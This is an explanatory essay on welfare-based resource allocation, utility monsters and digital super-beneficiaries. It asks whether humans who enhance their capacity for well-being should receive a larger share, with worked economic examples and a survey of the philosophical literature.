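# Could humans enhance themselves to match digital super-beneficiaries, and should that earn them a larger share?

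## What a super-beneficiary is and what allocation by welfare means

A super-beneficiary is a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than any present human can. Shulman and Bostrom introduced the term in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), mainly with conscious software in mind. Allocation by welfare means sending resources wherever they produce the most well-being. Under this principle, super-beneficiaries would have a stronger claim to resources than people have. Humans might respond by acquiring the same capacity. Few philosophers have asked directly whether humans could do this or whether it should earn them a larger share, so most of the relevant arguments come from older debates about fairness, expensive tastes and human enhancement.

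Suppose a settlement has six units of energy to give out each day, and gives each unit to whoever would gain the most well-being from it. Ruth and Tomas are ordinary humans. Their neighbour is a digital mind that gains a thousand times as much well-being from a unit as either of them, and gains as much from the sixth unit as from the first, so it gets all six. Tomas now proposes to alter his brain until he gains from energy exactly as the digital mind does. If he succeeds, the rule no longer favours the digital mind over him and he can ask for some of the energy, perhaps half, but Ruth, who has changed nothing, still gets none.

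### Giving each unit to whoever gains most

The settlement follows welfare-based allocation, which gives resources to whoever would gain most from them, so that total welfare is as large as possible. Each allocation depends on marginal welfare, the extra well-being a being gets from one more unit of a resource. A first blanket on a freezing night may save Ruth's life, but a fourth adds almost nothing. Economists call this decline diminishing returns, and it is why the rule usually spreads resources among people instead of giving them all to one person.

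*Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) explains the logic using a cake. A larger slice gives each person more utility, or well-being, but each extra crumb adds less than the last. To maximize total utility, whoever cuts the cake has to divide it so that one more crumb would do the same good on any plate. If everyone turns cake into well-being in the same way, they end up with equal slices and equal well-being. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the rule aims only at the total. In practice, people differ in how much well-being they get from the same resources.

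Sen illustrates the problem with a disabled person who gets half the utility that a "pleasure-wizard" gets from any given income. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the wizard gains 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 from successive units of income, and the disabled person gains 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. With six units to share, the total is largest when the wizard gets four and the disabled person gets two, which yields 56 plus 18, or 74. An equal split yields 48 plus 24, or 72. Compared with the equal split, the first division raises the total by two but takes a third of the income and a quarter of the welfare from the person who was already worse off. Sen added that a badly off person need not have a low marginal gain. Often an extra unit helps such a person more than it would help anyone else, and then utilitarians would also give it to them. The problem arises when someone is badly off and also gains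 less from an extra unit, as is true of Ruth.

Sen's figures also apply to enhancement, though he was not writing about it. If the person on the lower scale moved up to the wizard's, each would get three of the six units, and total well-being would rise from 74 to 96. In the settlement, each extra unit of energy adds the same amount of well-being, so the total is the same whether the digital mind has all six units or shares them with the altered Tomas. His alteration would therefore give him energy without increasing total well-being.

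The shape of the curve therefore matters as much as its height. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) sorts extreme beneficiaries by that shape. A being whose gain per unit is high and constant takes everything indefinitely, while one whose gains diminish takes more than its neighbours but leaves them something. Barta's example of the constant case is a modified human whose stomach implant removes food as it accumulates, so that satiety never dulls the pleasure of eating.

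### The utility monster

Robert Nozick gave this problem its best-known form in 1974, in a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* excerpted as *Constraints and Animals*. He imagined "utility monsters", which get "enormously greater gains in utility" from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Under the simplest version of utilitarianism, people should produce the largest total well-being, which seems to require that everyone else be sacrificed to the monster. Nozick thought this unacceptable. Shulman and Bostrom misquote "gains" as "sums", a small slip that matters because the argument depends on how much the monster would gain from the next transfer. A being that already had a vast total of well-being but could gain no more would have no claim under the rule.

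Nozick was discussing the treatment of animals, and his next sentence puts humans in the utility monster's place. If people always gain far more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses, they are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, and a rule of maximizing welfare would make animals too subordinate to people.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubted that anyone can imagine such a being. He pictured a world of several billion people on starvation rations, with all other resources going to the monster. A small fraction of those resources would relieve the misery, so this division would maximise total welfare only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as that of the luckiest human. The gap would resemble the one between the best human life and the life of an oyster, if oysters are conscious. Parfit thought a utilitarian could add that people might begin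 to lose confidence in their right to equality with so god-like a being. He called the example a deep impossibility, meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including those of human nature, but he held that even a deep impossibility is a partial test of a moral principle.

Parfit's doubt has less force against the digital mind in the settlement. His factor of millions comes from the billions of people the monster displaces. A digital mind competing with Ruth for one unit of energy only needs to gain more from it than she would, and a factor of two is enough, as Sen's wizard shows. Software also need not share the limits of human nature, and Barta makes the related point that creating sentient artificial agents could turn the monster from a thought experiment into a real claimant. Stroppa gives a different reply in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, a paper about ranking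 whole populations, arguing that we can judge that no amount of goodness in one life could make up for the absence of everybody else's without picturing how good the monster's life is.

### Efficiency and moral status

Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" instead of "monster", which they consider pejorative because such beings may simply have great needs or lead extraordinarily good lives. A super-beneficiary is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They list nine ways a digital mind might become one, including faster thinking and cheaper upkeep.

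Shulman and Bostrom use the word super-patient for a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests count for more than equally strong human interests. They take the idea from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that the weight of an interest should depend on the moral status of whoever has it, which depends in turn on psychological capacities. Suppose there is one dose of painkiller, and either Ruth or another being can have it. A super-patient should get the dose even if the drug would spare each of them the same amount of pain, because its pain weighs more than Ruth's. A super-beneficiary should get it because the drug would spare it more pain than it would spare Ruth. Many philosophers reject super-patients because they think humans already have full moral status and nothing can exceed it. The case for super-beneficiaries requires only the milder assumption that a digital mind's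 well-being matters as much as a human's. Tomas is likewise not asking anyone to give his interests extra weight.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use the term more loosely. They define super-beneficiaries by the size of their individual capacity for welfare, regardless of efficiency. A mind with a thousand times Ruth's capacity that needed ten thousand times her energy to fill it would meet their definition but not Shulman and Bostrom's. Welfare-based allocation would on average favour Ruth over that mind, so efficiency is the better measure for questions about shares.

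### One mind or a great many

A human can also lose out to a large number of ordinary minds. Parfit imagined an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living but whose combined happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this population another utility monster. It is much easier to imagine than Nozick's, and differs only in that the extra happiness comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of any one of them.

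Shulman and Bostrom mention both threats in their abstract, but the body of the paper lists the ease of copying software as the first path to super-beneficiary status. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2022), David Mathers objected that if digital minds come to outnumber humans, they will probably produce more well-being in total, but it does not follow that any one of them, or even the whole population, converts resources into well-being better than humans do. He allowed that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put the passage in the wrong section.

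The objection is right about copying, but it does not apply to another of their examples that looks similar, in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of life instead of one, so each of those minds, leading a life no better than Ruth's, would use energy 120 times as efficiently as she does. Each would therefore meet the definition of a super-beneficiary on its own.

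Forecasters expect a large population of digital minds sooner than individual super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025, a group that probably over-represents those who take digital minds seriously. The median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Respondents also estimated how much of all digital welfare would come, after ten years, from individuals with more than a thousand times a human's capacity. The median was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Tomas might match any one digital mind by altering himself, but he would still be a single claimant against a billion of them.

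### Beings who do not yet exist

Suppose now that the digital mind is only a design rather than a resident of the settlement, and that the settlement can use its energy either to heat Ruth's house or to start the mind up. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Heating the house is better for Ruth, and leaving the mind unbuilt is worse for nobody, because the mind would never exist. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people".

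They doubt that many people would accept a strict version, in which we have duties only to those who already exist, because nobody would then have a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. Mathers replied that there are two claims here. The first is that creating happy beings is neutral, and the second is that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off. The climate example counts against the second claim, and a person could reject that claim and still hold that nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries.

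Person-affecting views offer Ruth little protection beyond that because, as Shulman and Bostrom observe, once the mind is running, its interests count too. These views don't hold Tomas back at all, because he already exists. Any well-being he gains from the alteration is a gain for someone, provided that the person who wakes up afterwards is still Tomas. Stroppa makes the more general point that the monster may be a member of the original population.

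### Why the problem is not only for utilitarians

Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict utilitarian would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Most people are not strict utilitarians, and many believe that giving away their own possessions on that scale is more than duty requires and that seizing other people's is wrong.

Those convictions protect what people already own, but they don't settle who should get public money, hospital beds, or land and energy that nobody owns yet. Nearly everyone gives some weight to how much a resource would help when deciding who should get these. Sen pointed out in 1979 that a person can have a claim because they are badly off or because they could gain a lot. A theory that gives some weight to both is no longer utilitarian, but under it a larger potential gain still strengthens a claim.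 Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment to everyone has to shrink until humans cannot live on it. If the state instead pays out according to benefit, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind before it buys a day for a human.

Mathers thought this too quick. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people regard that as unfair discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more to survive. This is a good reply, but it reverses the effect of capacity rather than removing it from the calculation. A rule that brings everyone up to a decent standard of living gives more to Ruth, who needs more energy to reach it, and would give Tomas less after his alteration than before. Capacity is irrelevant only under a rule that ignores how resources affect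 their recipients, such as equal shares or respect for existing property, and equal shares could leave humans with little if digital minds greatly outnumbered them.

Tomas's new power would be a cultivated capacity, meaning one that a being deliberately chooses to acquire. There are four main positions on how such a capacity should affect his share. The first is that a gain in well-being is worth the same however a being came to be capable of it, so Tomas's claim would equal the digital mind's. The second is that people who choose a capacity that takes many resources to satisfy should supply those resources from their own share. The third is that shares should not depend on individual capacity at all, whether a being was born with it, built with it or chose it. The fourth extends an argument that Nicholas Agar made in 2010 against creating "posthumans", and holds that humans should neither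 create such beings nor become them.

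## When a greater capacity for welfare earns a larger share

Tomas expects the settlement to give him more energy once he gets more well-being out of it. Under welfare-based allocation, some alterations would increase his share, but others would not, and one natural kind of improvement would reduce it. The rule allocates energy by marginal welfare alone, so an alteration strengthens his claim only if it increases the well-being he would gain from the next unit of energy. He could become much happier, or much better at using energy, without increasing that gain.

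### Why resources move until gains are equal

Suppose the settlement has 100 units of energy to divide between Tomas and his neighbour, each of whom gains less from every further unit. If one more unit would raise Tomas's well-being by 5 and losing it would lower his neighbour's by 3, moving it raises the total by 2. Transfers keep raising the total until one more unit would benefit both equally, as with Sen's cake. If Tomas gets x units, the total is u(x) + v(100 − x), where u is his well-being and v is his neighbour's. It is largest when u′(x) = v′(100 − x), where the prime marks the gain from a small extra amount. Sen warned that this rule can fail where gains increase over some range, as they may for a being that needs a minimum of energy to function at all.

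In 1879 the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, reached the same result by imagining someone handing out resources in small amounts, each to whoever would gain most from it. He concluded that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more resources, though in a famine the shares would approach equality.

Edgeworth defined a person with greater capacity as one who gets more pleasure from the same means, and also a larger increase in pleasure from the same addition to them. He conceded that the two "may not go together", and thought that, roughly speaking, the amount of pleasure would matter for how large a population should be and the increase for how to divide resources. A rule that maximizes total welfare divides a fixed supply only according to how much each being would gain from more resources, whatever its level of welfare.

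### Enjoying more and wasting less

Kaplow (2008), in *Optimal Policy with Heterogeneous Preferences*, distinguishes several ways one person can benefit more than another from the same good. He was writing about taxes, tastes and disabilities, but his categories fit enhancement well.

One is intensity. Two people may tire of ice cream at the same rate, while one gets twice as much pleasure from any quantity. A simple formula for this is u = a ln x, where u is welfare, x is the amount of the resource, a is the being's capacity, and the logarithm ln x rises by the same amount each time x doubles. The gain from a little more is a/x per unit. Setting the two parties' gains equal makes their shares proportional to a, so with capacities of 1 and 9, Tomas gets 10 units and the digital mind gets 90. Each would then gain about 0.1 from another unit.

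If Tomas raises his capacity from 1 to 3, the shares become 25 and 75. The rule gives him the extra 15 units because they add about 2.7 to his well-being and reduce the digital mind's by only about 1.6. Because of that loss, the digital mind might want to enhance itself in turn. If Tomas reaches 9, each party gets 50, so enhancement works here as he hoped.

Efficiency works differently. Suppose Tomas insulates his house so that each unit of energy heats it as well as nine units did. He is soon comfortable, and then another unit does little for him, while Ruth is still shivering in her draughty house. The insulation makes each unit more effective, but it also brings him closer to having enough. Which effect is larger depends on how fast returns diminish.

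Economists measure that speed with a number, n. When a being's resources rise by 1%, its gain from the next unit falls by about n%. Logarithmic welfare has n = 1. For other values of n, a being that makes each unit go b times as far has welfare u = (bx)^(1−n)/(1−n), and its gain from a little more is b^(1−n) × x^(−n). Setting the gains equal makes shares proportional to b^((1−n)/n). With n = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so beings with b = 1 and b = 9 get 10 and 90 of 100 units. With n = 1 the exponent is zero and they get 50 each. With n = 2 the exponent is −1/2, and the more efficient being gets only 25 units.

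The table shows how many of 100 units go to a being with nine times its neighbour's capacity, either in intensity or in efficiency. The intensity column uses the same curves multiplied by a, which makes shares proportional to a^(1/n).

| How fast returns diminish (n) | Nine times the intensity | Nine times the efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | 100 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 99 | 90 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 |
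| 3/2 | 81 | 32 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |

If n is 2 and Tomas starts at an efficiency of 1 against a digital mind at 9, he holds 75 units. Tripling his efficiency would cut his share to about 63, and matching the digital mind would cut it to 50. He would still be better off, because 50 units at an efficiency of 9 would give him as much welfare as 450 units at an efficiency of 1. So he has a good reason to enhance himself, even though his share would shrink.

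Most estimates of n for present-day people are above 1. Groom and Maddison (2015), in *Non identical quadruplets*, combined four methods and reached a best guess of 1.5 for the United Kingdom. Their margin of error excluded 1, which was the Treasury's official figure at the time. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six large happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries and found values between 1.19 and 1.34. With n in that range, a being with nine times the efficiency would get between 36 and 41 units, and its neighbour would get the rest.

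*Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) gives reasons not to put much weight on the exact figures.

Survey estimates assume that each step on a ten-point happiness scale represents the same change in happiness, and that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Estimates based on how people save or take risks assume that these choices show how much well-being money brings, but the choices show only which options people prefer. All of these estimates come from ordinary humans, and an enhancement might change how well-being rises with money.

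When both parties have constant returns, the one that gains more welfare per unit of resources gets everything, whether its advantage lies in intensity or efficiency. Ghatanathoah (2012), in *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, reads Nozick's utility monster as a case of this kind. Under these conditions, Tomas would get nothing even if he reached 99% of the digital mind's capacity.

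### A higher baseline

An alteration might also make Tomas happier by the same amount whatever he has. His welfare would then be u = ln x + d, where the constant d doesn't affect how much he gains from another unit. He and an unaltered neighbour would therefore get 50 units each, however large d was.

Some of the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom imagine could have high welfare but gain little or nothing from extra resources. One might want nothing except that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, its life goes perfectly, and no amount of energy could improve it. A mind that wants only for a red button to be pressed once has a claim only to the resources needed to press it. Kaplow's treatment of public goods gives a more familiar example. Someone who comes to love national parks may be better off than before, but if the parks do not change how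 much they would benefit from extra money, a utilitarian has no reason to alter their taxes.

A higher baseline becomes a disadvantage once the worse off have priority. Hammitt describes a prioritarian rule as one that adds up g(u) instead of welfare u, where g rises more slowly as u increases, so a gain counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. Suppose each unit of energy adds one unit of welfare to either party, but Tomas starts with 30 units of welfare and Ruth with none. Total welfare is the same however the settlement divides the energy. With any priority for the worse off, however slight, the best division gives Tomas 35 units of energy and Ruth 65, which brings both to a welfare of 65.

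Priority also weakens claims based on intensity, because it adds a second source of diminishing returns. A digital mind with constant returns and nine times Tomas's capacity would get all 100 units under a rule that maximized the total. If g has the curved form used above for efficiency, the same formula gives the shares under priority. The mind gets 90 units with mild priority (n = 1/2), 50 with a logarithmic g, and 25 with stronger priority (n = 2). Whether greater intensity earns a larger share under a prioritarian rule therefore depends on how much priority the rule gives the worse off.

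### Which enhancements help a claim

Faster thought looks like a clear gain. Suppose Tomas runs as an upload at nine times Ruth's speed, and needs as much energy for each day he experiences as she needs for hers. He is then like nine people living in one house, and total welfare is highest when he gets 90 of the 100 units of energy, however fast returns diminish. If he can also choose his speed, he can spend extra energy on experiencing more time instead of on more comfort. Shulman and Bostrom expect the returns from this to be close to constant at low speeds and to fall as hardware nears its limits. While returns stay constant, maximizing total welfare would leave Ruth only the units that benefit her more than they would benefit Tomas.

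Needing less energy to stay alive can reduce or increase a person's share. If Ruth's body uses 20 units before any energy can improve her life, and her welfare beyond that follows a logarithm, she gets 60 of the 100 units and a neighbour without such a body gets 40. Becoming an upload with no such need would reduce her share to 50. Kaplow compares this kind of difference to a head start, such as good eyesight that spares a person the price of glasses, and it lowers a claim even under utilitarianism. But the effect can reverse when there is too little energy to keep everyone alive. Whoever needs least can then live longest on the supply, and a rule that counts years of life will favour them. Needing less energy for each comfort, rather than a smaller fixed amount to stay alive, works like Tomas's insulation.

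More intense pleasure comes closest to multiplying welfare. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them by nearly as much. An engineered mind might have pleasures as strong as those pains. If such a change scaled up everything Tomas enjoys, including what he gains from more energy, his claim would grow. If it only let him feel bliss without using energy, it would raise his baseline. Removing boredom would instead make his gains fall more slowly as he received more.

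Higher mood seems the clearest example of a raised baseline. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher David Pearce, who proposes engineering people to live on "gradients of bliss" instead of moving between pleasure and pain. Tomas's claim would not change if the steps between better and worse states stayed the same size, and it would weaken if they shrank.

Some evidence links mood to the gain from resources. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness stops rising at higher incomes only among the least happy 20% of people. Among the happiest, it rises faster above $100,000 than below, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. These findings compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if someone's mood improved. The study also measured income on a logarithmic scale, where each extra dollar can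 add less happiness than the last even as the line gets steeper.

### What tax theory does with unequal capacities

Tax economists have faced a version of this problem for a century and have mostly set it aside. *De Gustibus non est Taxandum* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2015) quotes Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1928 that taking account of differences in people's capacity for enjoyment was "impossible in practice". It also quotes James Mirrlees, whose 1971 model still dominates the field, as saying of differences in taste that "it is natural to assume them away".

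Kaplow included these differences in his model, in which a government that could see exactly how people differ would set a separate income tax for each type. People who get more welfare from a given income might then pay more, less or the same, depending on how they differ and on how much priority the worse off receive. A utilitarian government would tax people with greater intensity less, people with a head start more, and people with a higher baseline the same. It would tax people with greater efficiency less when n is below 1 and more when n is above 1. Kaplow pointed out that some earlier findings about differing tastes in general had come from modelling them in only one of these ways.

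Governments usually can't see such differences, so they have to work through the prices of goods. If n is below 1, efficient users of a good buy more of it and have the stronger claim to help, and the same is true of inefficient users if n is above 1. A subsidy on the good therefore favors the people with the stronger claim in both cases. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) likewise finds that intervening in goods markets can usefully supplement an income tax when people differ in their tastes as well as their earning power.

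The distinction matters for ordinary people when they fall ill. Hammitt cites several studies suggesting that, when insurance covers their treatment, people in poor health gain less from extra spending because they can do less with it. If they have to pay for treatment themselves, they need more money. The same illness can therefore weaken or strengthen a utilitarian claim to income, depending on who pays for treatment.

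Lockwood and Weinzierl asked how a society should tax income if it compensates people for low ability but holds them responsible for their tastes. In their model, a worker with twice the ordinary ability and an ordinary appetite for consumption behaves exactly like one with ordinary ability and twice the appetite, so the tax authority cannot tell them apart. They showed that if appetite tends to rise with income, the best tax system redistributes less than it would if ability explained every difference in earnings. If appetite falls with income, the best system may redistribute more. If people are responsible for their tastes, an appetite that Tomas had given himself would not justify a transfer to him, even if it increased his gain from every unit.

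### Comparing welfare between beings

All the shares above depend on knowing that one being's capacity is 1 and another's is 9, and behaviour can't establish this. Shulman and Bostrom note that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same number leaves its choices unchanged. If Tomas's pleasures and pains all became nine times as intense, he would make the same choices as before. So nobody could tell from his choices alone that he had received the kind of enhancement that most reliably strengthens a claim.

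One common solution is to fix the scale by convention. Hammitt describes a method that sets everyone's welfare at 0 in one reference situation and 1 in another, such as having a little energy and having a lot. This allows comparison but removes any difference in intensity, so Tomas and the digital mind would get equal shares if their curves had the same shape. Shulman and Bostrom object that methods that weight every agent's preferences equally could count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, say that economists have no agreed way to scale the welfare of people with different preferences. They suggest using principles of fairness to choose the scale, which means the scale already includes a judgement about who should get what.

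Edgeworth was more hopeful. He proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as the same size for everyone, and expected better measurement to follow. He also thought that more evolved beings had a greater capacity for pleasure, which shows how easily a ranking of capacities can reflect the prejudices of whoever makes it. Hammitt concludes that adjusting for people's ability to turn resources into well-being "seems impractical", partly because nobody could tell whether a given person was a utility monster. He would use observable attributes such as income and health instead.

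Digital minds add further difficulties. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether all welfare depends on subjective experience or whether goals and preferences could be enough. It may also be unclear how many beings there are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, published in 2026, notes that one piece of hardware or software can serve several roles, which makes it hard to say where one moral patient ends and another begins.

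The number of minds can change the shares considerably. Suppose n is 2 and Tomas is dividing 100 units with a data centre. If it houses nine minds like his own, they get 90 units between them. A single mind with nine times his intensity would get 75, and one with nine times his efficiency would get 25.

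## The view that capacity counts however it was acquired

Suppose the settlement could measure capacity reliably and found that Tomas now gains as much from each unit of energy as the digital mind does. A welfarist, who judges a distribution only by the well-being it produces, would give their claims equal weight, even though Tomas chose his capacity and the mind was given its capacity by engineers.

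The reasoning is most intuitive for pain. Suppose three patients have equally bad migraines. One inherited the condition, one got it from a badly designed implant, and one got it after taking up boxing against medical advice. An hour without pain does each of them the same good, so a doctor who has only one pill and wants to relieve as much pain as possible has no reason to consider how they got their migraines. A welfarist reasons the same way about pleasure and anything else that makes a life go well.

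The digital mind did nothing to earn its capacity, so anyone who gives it more energy because it gains more must explain why the same gain should not count when Tomas receives it.

Tomas may still receive little even if his claim is equal. If neither being's gains diminish as it receives more, every division between them yields the same total benefit, so he needs a separate tie-breaking principle to be sure of half.

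### What different rules encourage

Welfarists can also defend their rule by pointing to the tastes and capacities it encourages people to develop. The argument comes from Kaplow's *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (2006), which is about ordinary human tastes. Someone with an expensive taste needs more resources than others to reach the same level of welfare. Philosophers had mostly debated whether society should compensate people who choose such tastes, like Ronald Dworkin's character Louis, but Kaplow asked why anyone would choose one.

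On Kaplow's definition, a taste is expensive only if it leaves its holder worse off on the same income. A liking for costly things is not enough. If one person enjoys a $5 good and another enjoys a $10 good twice as much, they get equal well-being from equal incomes, and neither has an expensive taste. Because an expensive taste makes its holder worse off, Kaplow calls choosing one "prima facie irrational". People might still acquire one carelessly, on a whim or by mistake.

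How strongly people want to avoid expensive tastes depends on how society responds to them. If society adjusts everyone's resources until all are equally well off, a person loses nothing by having an expensive taste and gains nothing by learning to live well on less. Kaplow noted that only full equality of welfare removes these gains and losses entirely. With partial compensation, people still benefit from having less expensive tastes, but by a smaller amount.

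Under a utilitarian rule, a person whose expensive taste reduces the welfare they get from each unit of resources also receives fewer resources. This gives people an incentive to develop inexpensive tastes, and if everyone did so, everyone's well-being would rise.

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. Suppose the settlement has grown to a thousand ordinary people with 50,000 units of energy to share, and each person's welfare is the square root of the energy they receive. Everyone starts with 50 units and has a welfare of about 7.1. Tomas then doubles the welfare he gets from any amount of energy.

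| Rule | Tomas's energy | Tomas's welfare | Everyone else's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal welfare | 12.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Largest total welfare | 199 | 28.2 | 7.1 |

If he had halved his capacity instead, his welfare would have fallen to 3.5 under equal resources and to 1.8 under the rule that maximizes total welfare. If all thousand people double their capacity, each gets 50 units and a welfare of 14.1 under any of the three rules. But an individual has no reason to enhance first under equal welfare, and has the strongest reason under the maximizing rule. A welfarist can count the incentive to enhance as a merit because it leads people to get more welfare from the same energy.

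Kaplow similarly argued that people may take less care to avoid acquiring expensive tastes by accident if society insures them against it.

Everyone gets the promised gain only if everyone takes part. If the other 999 people double their capacity and Ruth does not, the maximizing rule cuts her energy to 12.5 units and halves her welfare to 3.5. These figures exclude whatever people waste by enhancing themselves only to keep up with each other.

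Kaplow's conclusion also depended on expensive tastes going with smaller gains from extra resources. His tax model shows that this condition fails for differences in efficiency when returns diminish quickly. If n is 2 and Tomas doubles his efficiency, the utilitarian rule reduces his energy from 50 units to 35, and he keeps only about three-fifths of the welfare he would have gained on his old share. The rule then works like partial compensation. If he instead cuts the energy he needs to stay alive by 20 units, nearly all of the saving goes to other people, so he has hardly any reason to do it.

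The rule can even reward a change that lowers total welfare. Suppose Tomas and Ruth have nine units of energy to share, and each gains one unit of welfare from each unit of energy. Every division gives the same total, so they split the energy evenly and each has a welfare of 4.5. Tomas then makes himself dependent on energy. His welfare is now −10 without any, but each unit raises it by two. The rule therefore gives him all nine units. His welfare rises to 8, Ruth's falls to zero, and the total drops from 9 to 8. Tomas gains from acquiring an expensive taste because his share depends on how much the next unit would help him, not on how well off he is.

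A welfarist who chooses rules by their results can decide in advance not to reward changes like Tomas's. But then the settlement has to depend on how he acquired his capacity, because rewarding it will affect what other people do to themselves.

Otterholt's *The Taste Approach* makes a broader case for changing what people need instead of what they have. It writes well-being as income divided by the cost of a person's tastes, W = I/C, so halving the cost does as much good as doubling the income, and it need not use more of the planet's resources. Otterholt complains that philosophers had argued for thirty years about whether to compensate people for expensive tastes without discussing how to cultivate cheaper ones. Otterholt also expects that cheaper tastes could let people in rich countries live equally well on less, which would free resources for poor countries. On that plan, Tomas's enhancement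 would do good by reducing his share, but he hopes to increase it.

### From equal moral status to equal shares

The best-known principle for disregarding a being's origins is the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Under this principle, beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake.

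Proponents of this view support it with human cases. Most people no longer think that bloodline or caste affects moral status, or that a child matters less because the parents used in vitro fertilization. Even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned infant would have the same status as any other infant. Origins can still matter through their effects. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a child to develop without a brain, that child's status would differ from other children's, but only because the child had no mind.

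The principle covers the digital mind directly but Tomas only by extension, because he existed before his alteration. Extending it to him seems safe for moral status, since nobody comes to matter less by having surgery or learning to read. However, Tomas chose to change, whereas the children in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's examples had no say in how they came about. His choice may affect what he can ask other people to pay for, though it does not affect whether he matters.

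Equal status also leaves open how much anyone should get. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves point out that parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to an identical one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that a younger patient may have a stronger claim to a life-saving treatment than an older one because the younger patient will benefit more, and that a promise can give someone a claim that others lack.

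They also allow that the law might treat two similar minds differently because of their origins. If someone illegally mass-produced copies of a mind, for example, the law might limit the copies' political power to deter others. By the same reasoning, a settlement could discount the kind of dependence Tomas gave himself without denying that he matters as much as anyone.

An argument from equal status to equal shares must therefore also assume that equal gains to beings of equal status matter equally, and that each unit should go wherever the gain is largest. The second assumption is welfare-based allocation. People who favour equal shares, or who put existing property first, can fully accept the ontogeny principle and still refuse Tomas's request.

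Tomas could also make his case without the principle. He is not a duplicate of the digital mind, and the two extra premises require only that he have equal status and gain as much as it does. The principle helps him mainly against people who would dismiss him as a lesser being because his new capacity is artificial.

### Utilitarian replies to the utility monster

If Tomas's claim succeeds, he may become a utility monster from Ruth's point of view. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) tries to make that prospect less alarming by imagining a monster that starts out suffering terribly and cannot die, and a pile of resources that nobody yet owns. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the being should get everything. If he is right, it is not absurd in general for one individual's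 interests to outweigh everybody else's.

Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's original monster seems so different. People may be unable to imagine unlimited happiness, so they picture a being that is already happy and has little left to gain. Or they may feel that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Neither explanation strengthens the claim of Tomas, who starts with an ordinary life and wants a better one. Any limit on happiness would also limit his capacity, and giving priority to the worse off would put Ruth ahead of him.

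Chappell's example does support the claim of the Tomas who made himself dependent on energy. Without energy, he suffers as much as anyone else at −10, and it seems harsh to leave him in that state because he chose to become dependent. The welfarist's intuition that origins are irrelevant is strongest in this case, but acting on it here also creates the worst incentive.

Utilitarians can also say that Nozick's example relies on our sense that taking things from people is wrong. Chappell first removes that worry by supposing that the resources are unowned. He then brings it back by imagining that humanity has only a few years left in any case, and that people could relieve the being's remaining suffering only by giving up their possessions and dying early. He concedes that it is much less obvious that they should do so, but he still defends the utilitarian answer and suggests that critics may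 be biased towards whoever happens to hold the resources already. A welfarist could give Ruth the same reply if Tomas asked for energy that she already owned.

### Benefits for people who already exist

Enhancement can appeal to people with person-affecting views, who see no benefit in creating digital minds. Suppose the settlement can use 100 units of energy either to build a new mind that will enjoy 1,000 units of welfare or to enhance Ruth, giving her another 300. A maximizer would build the mind, while someone with a person-affecting view would enhance Ruth.

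Existing people could in principle become super-beneficiaries by some routes. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about faster thought, which they consider especially relevant to person-affecting views because a mind that starts out slow can later run faster.

Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* includes a version of the ontogeny principle. Under another of its principles, the interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new beings, and people should not create beings they expect to harm those interests. Enhancing Ruth creates no new being, provided she survives the change as the same person.

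In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shows how large the benefits to existing people could be. He asks when to develop AI far more capable than humans, setting aside future generations and digital minds with moral status. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If such AI led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the technology has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

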